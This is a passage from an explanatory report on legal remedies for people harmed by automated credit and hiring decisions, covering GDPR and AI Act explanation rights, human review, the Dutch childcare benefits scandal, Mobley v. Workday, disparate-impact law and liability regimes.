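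EPIC and two other consumer groups told the attorney general in October that deployers could still use parts of the draft to evade responsibility. Business groups want more time to comply, and the attorney general's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has brought and how many times it has offered a chance to correct a violation. That requirement expires at the start of 2030, so the law guarantees only two reports.

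## Giving the affected person reasons and a human review

A person turned down by an automated system usually cannot wait for an auditor or regulator to investigate. She can ask for an explanation of the decision, and sometimes for a human to review it. Her rights depend on where she lives, how much of the decision the system made, and which organisation she asks.

### When a score is itself a decision

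Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

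These rights are hard to use when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ, she asked the German credit agency SCHUFA about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates it.

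In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. An agency whose scores are used this way must qualify for one of the three exceptions to the GDPR's ban on such decisions, and must explain its score to the person.

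The ruling does not specify how strong the influence has to be. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score clearly determines the outcome. If it refuses 60, a court would have to find out how the bank's staff handled the other 40. Amsterdam stated that Smart Check only gave advice, but a judge would still want to know how often employees rejected its flags, and whether an investigation affects someone as significantly as a refusal.

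### What an explanation has to contain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

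In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a woman whose creditworthiness had been assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the one she received, the firm would have to explain that too.

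A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must now show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Outside review is a reasonable compromise, but the applicant must depend on someone else to read material that she cannot see. It can also be slow. CK won a final judgment in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what it required.

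### The AI Act and the proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person made the final choice. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk. Systems that screen job applicants do too.

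It is not clear whether anyone can yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. The EU's 2026 amendments do not mention Article 86, and provisions that they did not postpone have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to hiring and credit until 2 December 2027, so until then a deployer can argue that its system is not high-risk and that it owes no explanation. The exemption for systems already on the market also appears to cover Article 86.

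The amendments also delayed deployers' duty under Article 26(11) to tell people that such a system is involved, a duty described in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026). Even if Article 86 already applies, many people will therefore not know that there is a system to ask about.

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a human could have made them. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A month later, talks with the European Parliament had not begun, and the Commission hoped Parliament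 would settle its position in early 2027, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026). The present rules still apply.

Another proposed change would let organisations charge for or refuse more requests for personal data. The GDPR already allows this when requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* explains that the Commission's draft would extend it to requests made for purposes other than protecting one's data. That could affect workers who want evidence for a dispute. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and that a trade union institute's study warns the proposal would weaken such rights.

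### Two letters about one refused loan

Americans who are refused credit have had a right to reasons since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give an unsuccessful applicant an "adverse-action notice" within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must include the specific main reasons for the refusal or explain how to get them. The lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. If the lender used a credit report, a separate law requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the right to see it and dispute errors.

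In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender could not avoid giving reasons by claiming that its algorithm was too complicated to explain. The duty to give reasons is in the statute, so it does not depend on the Bureau's guidance, and only Congress can repeal it.

The example of the invented bank that scored applicants on income and time in the job can show how much the form of a notice matters. Its applicant was recorded as earning £28,000 with two years in her job. She scored 0.36 and needed 0.50.

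| | Letter listing factors | Letter stating changes |
|---|---|---|
| What it tells her | "Your income is too low and you have been in your job too briefly" | "We would have approved the loan with £14,000 more income, or 3.5 more years in your job" |
| What it helps her contest | The bank's record of either fact, and the use of those facts | The same, and whether one correction would be enough |
| What it leaves out | How far she was from approval | Whether smaller changes to both facts would be enough |

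Suppose the bank has overlooked £9,000 from a second job and has her start date wrong by 18 months. The letter listing factors gives her a reason to check both records. The letter stating changes could discourage her, because neither correction is enough by itself to get her the loan. Together they add 0.15 to her score (0.09 for the income and 0.06 for the time in her job), raising it to 0.51, so she should get the loan. A better letter would list both the factors and the changes, along with the facts the bank had recorded. In the EU, she can request those facts under Article 15 anyway.

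Neither letter would reveal a difference between groups. Suppose the bank approves 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women, partly because more women have recently changed jobs after having children. The impact ratio is 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule. Yet each of the 58 women refused could receive an accurate letter, the same one a man with her record would get. Even if all 58 compared their letters, they would not know what share of women or men the bank had approved.

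In CK's case, a court-appointed expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores, calculated by the same rule, from the six months before and after hers. If the list also recorded people's sex or ethnicity, it could be used to compare scores between groups. But it would contain other people's data, so under the ruling an authority or court would have to decide how much of it CK could see.

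### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The judges in CK's case also relied on these guidelines. Colorado's new right to human review applies only where review is commercially reasonable.

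A reviewer with the authority to overturn a decision also needs information that the system did not use. In the loan example, she needs the applicant's payslips and employment contract, the facts the bank recorded, and an explanation of how those facts affected the score. She also needs enough time to compare the applicant's documents with the bank's records, and a manager who will not penalize her for approving someone the system refused.

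The number of decisions reviewers reverse can be a misleading measure of how well they do their job. Suppose ten of every 100 refusals are wrong, and a reviewer reverses 20 of the 100 at random. On average, she corrects two of the ten mistakes and reverses 18 refusals that were right. An organisation could learn more by mixing some files with known errors into her work and counting how many she catches.

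### How people use the scores they are given

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI without racial preferences. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates in up to 90 per cent of cases. Recruiters filling real vacancies may be more careful, but the experiment shows that a human reviewer can pass on a model's bias.

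Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right, and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

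By contrast, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This did not happen in the third, whose participants were civil servants, but that experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful.

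People can misuse a score by ignoring it selectively. Alex Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score with a recommendation. For defendants rated a moderate risk, judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation if the defendant was Black.

Evidence from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. A technical fault had caused the system to show staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding the system could require a supervisor's approval. The staff also had information from the call and from official records, which may be why they did better than Wilson's participants, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

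### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, because someone is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve it.

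This is a convincing argument against using a reviewer to excuse a bad system, but a less convincing one against letting people appeal, because most of the experiments concern someone who sees a score while making a first decision. An applicant who appeals brings new evidence, such as a payslip, which a reviewer can check even if they are bad at detecting errors in scores.

A reviewer can also end up taking the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the human operator for an accident protects the technology and the organisation behind it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a control-room light made it appear closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators still received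 much of the blame.

An employee who confirms a system's flags may be unable to catch its mistakes. If she has four minutes for each file and no reason for the score, her signature shows that she handled the file last, but not that she could have prevented the mistake. An investigator should ask what she would have had to notice, and whether that information was available to her.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

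Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authorities check afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the authorities used a model to decide which applications to examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each new application a risk score. An official then manually checked the applications with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

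The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners living legally in the country could be fully entitled to the benefit, so the authorities had no need to treat citizenship as a sign of risk. They had also kept unnecessary records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens.

According to Amnesty, the official who checked a flagged application received no explanation of its score, so she could not know that the applicant's citizenship had raised the score, and she had no particular fact to verify. If she found a missing signature or receipt, it could easily seem to confirm the suspicion. Meanwhile, the authorities could stop the family's payments.

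The model was only one way families came under suspicion. A fraud team also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped their clients' benefits. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one such case. The figure of nearly 35,000 wrongly accused parents is therefore not a count of the model's errors.

Strict rules turned small mistakes into large debts. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution, the authorities could reclaim the whole €10,000. If they also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, she lost the right to an affordable repayment plan.

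Parents who objected often could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. Officials wrote to ask for more evidence without saying what was missing, and gave some parents who requested their files pages that were largely blacked out. Going to court rarely helped, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The judges were human reviewers with time, authority and legal training, but they applied the same rule as the officials.

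The rights described above would have solved part of the problem. An explanation that identified the data used would have revealed the role of citizenship, because the model used it directly rather than through a proxy. The authorities could have replied that an official checked every flagged case, but after SCHUFA a court would have asked how much the score influenced that official. An explanation of the score would not, however, have changed the rule about repayment.

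In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authorities, wrote in a memo that the authorities had acted wrongly towards parents in the childminding case and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

The junior minister responsible, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and in January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next cabinet. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authorities. The Data Protection Authority fined them €2.75 million in December 2021, but this only moved money from one part of the state to another. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, but many then waited years for officials to assess their full losses.

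## Bringing a legal claim and getting a remedy

A rejected applicant whose review is unsuccessful can go to court, where a judge may order a remedy without finding that anyone deserves blame. *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) concerned a power company whose schooling and test requirements kept most of its Black workers out of better jobs and had little relation to performance at work. The lower courts found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the US Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not only the motives behind them.

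An employer can also deserve blame without breaking the law, for example if it knows that its screening model favors letters written by certain language models and does nothing about it. Discrimination law does not protect an applicant's choice of writing tool.

### What a claimant has to prove

In 1991, Congress wrote the rule from *Griggs* into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. As Manasturean explains in *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, the claimant must identify a practice and show that it has a significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then try to justify the practice. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refused a less harmful alternative.

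**A specific practice.** In *Wards Cove* (1989), the claimants relied on figures showing that an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and its other workers mostly white. The Supreme Court held that they had to identify the hiring practice responsible, since many innocent causes could produce such figures. This is hard for an applicant who doesn't know whether a person or a program turned her down. Even if she knows it was a program, she may be unable to tell whether the scoring model, the cut-off or the software that read her résumé was responsible. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 helps a little. If she can show that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A language model that turns a résumé directly into a "yes" or "no" seems a good candidate for this rule.

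To show a significant disparity, the claimant needs the results of many applicants and their group membership, and the employer usually holds both. Courts often look at statistical significance as well as the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool passes 1,000 of 10,000 applicants under 40 and 850 of 10,000 older ones. The impact ratio is 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the gap is about 3.7 standard deviations, and courts commonly treat anything beyond two or three as unlikely to be chance. The claimant also has to show that the tool caused the gap, which an expert could check using log files with each applicant's score and the cut-off.

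The employer has to prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Opacity can make this harder, because the employer may have bought a score that the vendor will not explain. Good evidence would be that people with higher scores later did the job better. Agreement with past hiring decisions is much weaker evidence, because a program can match past decisions by copying their bias, as the one at St George's did. A court can order the employer to produce any validation studies, and the claimant can subpoena the vendor's.

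In the invented hiring record, the model without the postcode passed every qualified applicant from both groups, so it would be a strong, less harmful alternative to the model that rejected everyone from group B. But an expert can show this only by retraining the model, which requires the training files and a record of who was qualified. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare three labels for the health algorithm because a hospital gave them its data.

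A claimant who wins a Title VII disparate-impact case can receive back pay, a job and an order to change the practice, but not punitive damages or compensation for distress. Federal law reserves those for intentional discrimination. This limit fits disparate-impact liability, which does not depend on blame.

Back pay is hard to divide when nobody knows who would have got the job. Suppose an employer rejected 240 qualified applicants from group B, and a fair process would have hired ten of them. If the lost pay is $30,000 per job, a court could divide the $300,000 total equally among all 240 applicants, who would get $1,250 each. Few lawyers would take a case for that amount, so applicants usually need to sue together.

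### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and been rejected every time. According to HR Dive, many of the rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred they were automated. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging race, age and disability discrimination.

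His own record proves little about bias, so he needs data on other applicants. If he had a 2 per cent chance at each job regardless of his race or age, he would still have about a 13 per cent chance of getting 100 rejections in a row.

Discrimination law mainly binds employers, so the court first had to decide whether it could apply to a vendor. Workday argued that it merely supplied a tool that applied its customers' criteria. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that, before ruling, the court asked the parties who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates. Cooley's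 *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes that she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claim continue. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) adds that she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

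This ruling partly addresses the problem of many hands, since a vendor can no longer avoid liability simply by pointing to its customers. But as Bussing stresses in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the judge was deciding a motion to dismiss, which tests whether the claimant would have a case if all his allegations were true. Mobley still has to prove that employers delegated these decisions and that the software had a disparate impact.

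In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective, which applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join. Workday objected that its customers used the software differently and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin held that the applicants were all challenging one policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen them. Workday also warned that the group could number hundreds of millions. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) quotes Lin's reply that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". The standard for allowing a collective at this stage is low, and Workday can ask the court to break it up once both sides have gathered evidence.

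Workday then argued that job applicants cannot claim disparate impact under the federal age discrimination law. The law's clause on disparate impact forbids an employer to classify "his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of age. Two federal appeals courts have held that this clause does not protect applicants. The AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a group for older Americans, told the court that "any individual" must include applicants or the phrase would be superfluous, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026).

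Lin sided with the applicants on 6 March 2026. Workday had also pointed out that Congress tried and failed to add applicants to the law, but she noted that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments, as HR Dive (2026) reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The collective could therefore spend years gathering evidence for a claim that a higher court later rejects.

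On 22 June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed, even for people who lived and applied for jobs outside California. The claimants allege that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters and that the rejections originated there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, whether or not its customers are liable.

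The same ruling allowed a claim about disability proxies to proceed. One claimant, a cancer survivor with asthma, says the software can infer poor health from medical leave and from patterns in a work history that match treatment and recovery. Lin had dismissed an earlier version of the claim in March because it contained no facts about how the software would do this. She also struck out two new claims that the claimants had no permission to add, one about Asian American applicants and one about Workday's use of the tools to hire its own staff.

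### Workday's defence and the evidence it can withhold

Workday calls the claims false. It says that its tools make no hiring decisions, its customers keep full control, the technology uses job qualifications and not protected traits, and it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups.

These points bear on different parts of the case. If customers decide for themselves, Workday may not be their agent, but the court would need to see how often they advance applicants whom the software ranked low. Showing that a model does not use race or age is a good defence against a claim of intentional discrimination but a poor one against a claim of disparate impact, because other inputs can act as proxies. Good test results would be much stronger evidence against disparate impact.

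The claimants have not seen those results. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. Workday said that attorney-client privilege applied because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were for legal advice. The company did not waive that privilege by mentioning its testing in a fact sheet.

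| Evidence the claimants wanted | The court's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Workday can withhold it | The tests were for legal advice |
| Data on applicants to Workday's customers | Workday need not produce it | Workday has no legal right to obtain it from customers on demand |
| Workday's reports to the government on its own workforce | Workday must produce them | It uses the same tools, so the reports bear on what it knew about disparities |

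The applicant data matter most because the claimants' experts could use them to run their own tests. The claimants sent subpoenas to Workday's customers, but some told the claimants to ask Workday. The judge encouraged both sides to find a solution.

The privilege has a reasonable justification, because a company that had to surrender every internal test might stop testing. But the ruling lets a vendor advertise its tests while hiding the results, and Maatman and colleagues therefore advise companies to have lawyers direct their testing. An employer that buys such a tool should insist on seeing the test results, because the employer may itself have to justify the tool in court.

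### Kistler v. Eightfold

A group of applicants is suing another vendor, Eightfold AI, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and others. The applicants do not claim discrimination. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*, the complaint alleges that Eightfold scraped data on more than a billion workers. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the system allegedly labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human read their applications.

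According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), the applicants say nobody told them about these reports, asked their permission or let them dispute the contents before employers rejected them. They need to show that the law covers Eightfold and that the company skipped the required steps, which they can do without other people's results. If the violation was wilful, the statute allows $100 to $1,000 for each person even without proof of financial loss.

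Eightfold asked the court in April 2026 to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it supplies software that employers use to analyse information from applicants for internal purposes. Much may depend on where the data came from. An employer's use of software to read the résumés it receives seems to fit Eightfold's description, but a vendor that adds data gathered elsewhere looks more like a credit agency. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that collecting data to train a model that scores workers for employers could make a company a consumer reporting agency. The Bureau has since withdrawn that guidance, but Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) points out that the statute has not changed.

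If the applicants win, Eightfold could still use the same scores, even if they are biased, as long as it sends the notices and obtains consent. But applicants who can see their files can correct mistakes, and if they pool those files, they may find the evidence of group differences that Mobley lacks.

### The federal government's retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to review their pending cases, including those about lending and housing. It also directed the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact.

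The order argues that the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. It claims that disparate-impact liability presumes discrimination wherever results differ, so employers balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits and cannot hire on merit. A month later, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and stopped funding state agencies that brought similar ones, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026).

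The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, made the legal case against liability for effects alone in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memorandum issued on 9 June 2026. The memorandum concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow such liability. On its reading, disparate impact is only a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and three changes are needed.

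| Issue | Wording of the 1991 law | The memorandum's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and selection tests are presumptively job related |
| Cause | The claimant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity | The claimant must also present facts supporting this when first filing the case |
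| Alternative | The claimant shows that the employer refuses an alternative practice | The claimant must prove that the alternative is equally effective, including in cost |

The change to the justification would matter most for a learned system. In the hiring example, an employer could say that people who live nearby may stay longer in the job. Because that is plausible, the employer would probably win under the memorandum without showing that the postcode predicts anything. The stricter rule on causes would also hurt applicants who cannot see the system, because they would need detailed facts before a court orders anyone to disclose them.

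The memorandum's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The case shows that the pressure on employers is real, but the Supreme Court ruled against the city because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The law already forbids the reaction that the memorandum warns about, although the memorandum says in a footnote that employers feel the pressure regardless.

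The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, argues in its reply to the memorandum that a statistical disparity has never been enough by itself to establish liability, since an employer can always justify its practice. It adds that Congress approved this form of liability in 1991, and that the memorandum relies on a recent voting-rights decision that did not concern employment.

The reply is stronger on the statute, because "business necessity" would be an odd phrase to use for mere convenience. But the constitutional argument may succeed, because the Supreme Court used similar reasoning in the voting-rights case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) see the memorandum as preparation for a challenge to *Griggs*.

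The change could also hurt white and male applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel itself says that disparate-impact law protects majority and minority groups equally. In several of the matched-pair tests, newer models favoured women and candidates with Black names, probably without any employer intending it. A man rejected by such a model would find it hard to prove intentional discrimination.

### Claims that remain in the United States

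The memorandum binds federal agencies but not courts, so applicants can still sue employers and vendors for disparate impact under Title VII. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. Because the agency refuses to pursue disparate-impact claims, applicants lose a public investigator that could demand records at no cost to them. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, but future claimants cannot expect the same support.

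State laws also remain. Law360 reports that New York and New Jersey recently adopted their own protections against disparate impact, and Colorado's new law leaves the state's existing discrimination law in force. An applicant's rights may therefore depend on where she lives or, after the June ruling on Workday, where the vendor has its headquarters.

The retreat has already affected testing. Economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had sought broad audits in recent years, but advised companies to keep auditing because they would need the data if sued. A lawyer added that courts are unlikely to hear many disputes about present decisions until after Trump leaves office, when a new administration may return to the old policy. An employer that stops testing now could therefore lack evidence when it has to defend those decisions.

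### What European law offers

EU discrimination law has a similar structure but gives claimants more help with evidence. If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice refused to interview a Russian-born software engineer, who wanted to know whom it had hired instead. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could take into account the company's refusal to disclose anything.

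The court had gone further in *Danfoss* (1989), which concerned a pay system that employees could not understand. Once women showed that their average pay was lower across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could help applicants rejected by an opaque model, but they would first need the average results for each group.

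In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to claim damages from people who were at fault. A court could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of the duty of care if they refused. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of the harm it had in mind. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

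The new Product Liability Directive became law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they were not careless. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.

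The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In most cases, it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

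These rules do little for a rejected job applicant. The directive compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves trigger liability. A patient has a better claim if a skin cancer detector misses her tumour because its training images included few people with dark skin. She could get compensation for the injury, and the gap in the training data would help to show that the detector was defective. If a hiring tool rejects a woman because of a similar gap in its training data, she has to rely on discrimination law, or on the GDPR if someone misused her data.

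### Fault, strict liability and compensation funds

According to the responsibility-gap argument, harm can occur without anyone being to blame. If so, the law still has to decide who bears the loss. In the invented case described earlier, a model learned to reject a job centre's CV template. It turned away 100 qualified people, and nobody could fairly be blamed for the first 40. Under fault liability, those 40 would get nothing. Strict liability would make the vendor or employer compensate all 100. A compensation fund would also pay everyone, with money from an industry levy or taxes.

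These regimes give vendors different reasons to test. Suppose an untested tool wrongly rejects 100 people a year, who lose an average of €5,000 each. Testing costs €50,000 and reduces wrongful rejections to 40 a year. Monitoring costs another €40,000 and reduces them to 25. Suppose also that courts treat testing, but not monitoring, as reasonable care. The vendor's total cost is as follows.

| Regime | No testing | Testing | Testing and monitoring |
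|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | €500,000 | €50,000 | €90,000 |
| Strict liability | €500,000 | €250,000 | €215,000 |
| Fund with a flat levy of €200,000 | €200,000 | €250,000 | €290,000 |
| Strict liability, but only one victim in 20 claims | €25,000 | €60,000 | €96,250 |

Under fault liability, the vendor tests but does not monitor, because once it has tested, it owes nothing for the remaining 40 people. Monitoring would cost the vendor €40,000 and prevent €75,000 of harm, but the benefit would go to the applicants. A court that knew enough about the technology could solve this by requiring monitoring too. Under strict liability, the vendor chooses to monitor without a court requiring it, because it pays for every mistake.

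A compensation fund financed by a flat levy gives vendors no financial reason to test their tools. The American fund for vaccine injuries charges every manufacturer the same tax, 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The missing incentive is less of a problem for vaccines because regulators test them strictly before sale. A fund for hiring tools would need similar checks, or a levy that rises with each vendor's record of harm. Someone would also have to decide who qualifies for compensation, and the Dutch parents found that this can be slow even when the government accepts responsibility.

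Disparate-impact law falls between fault-based and strict liability. The claimant need not prove carelessness or intent, but an employer is not liable if its practice is justified and no better one exists. An employer that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to look for a better practice before someone else finds one.

The last row of the table is probably closest to the current situation in hiring. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) suggests that there have been few lawsuits partly because many applicants do not know that employers used AI. If only one victim in 20 brings a claim, not testing is the cheapest option for a company even under strict liability. Collective actions can correct this by including people who would never have sued alone. A rule like the one in *Danfoss* can also correct it. Under that rule, a company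 that keeps its system opaque has to prove that the system does not discriminate, so it needs test results for its own defence.
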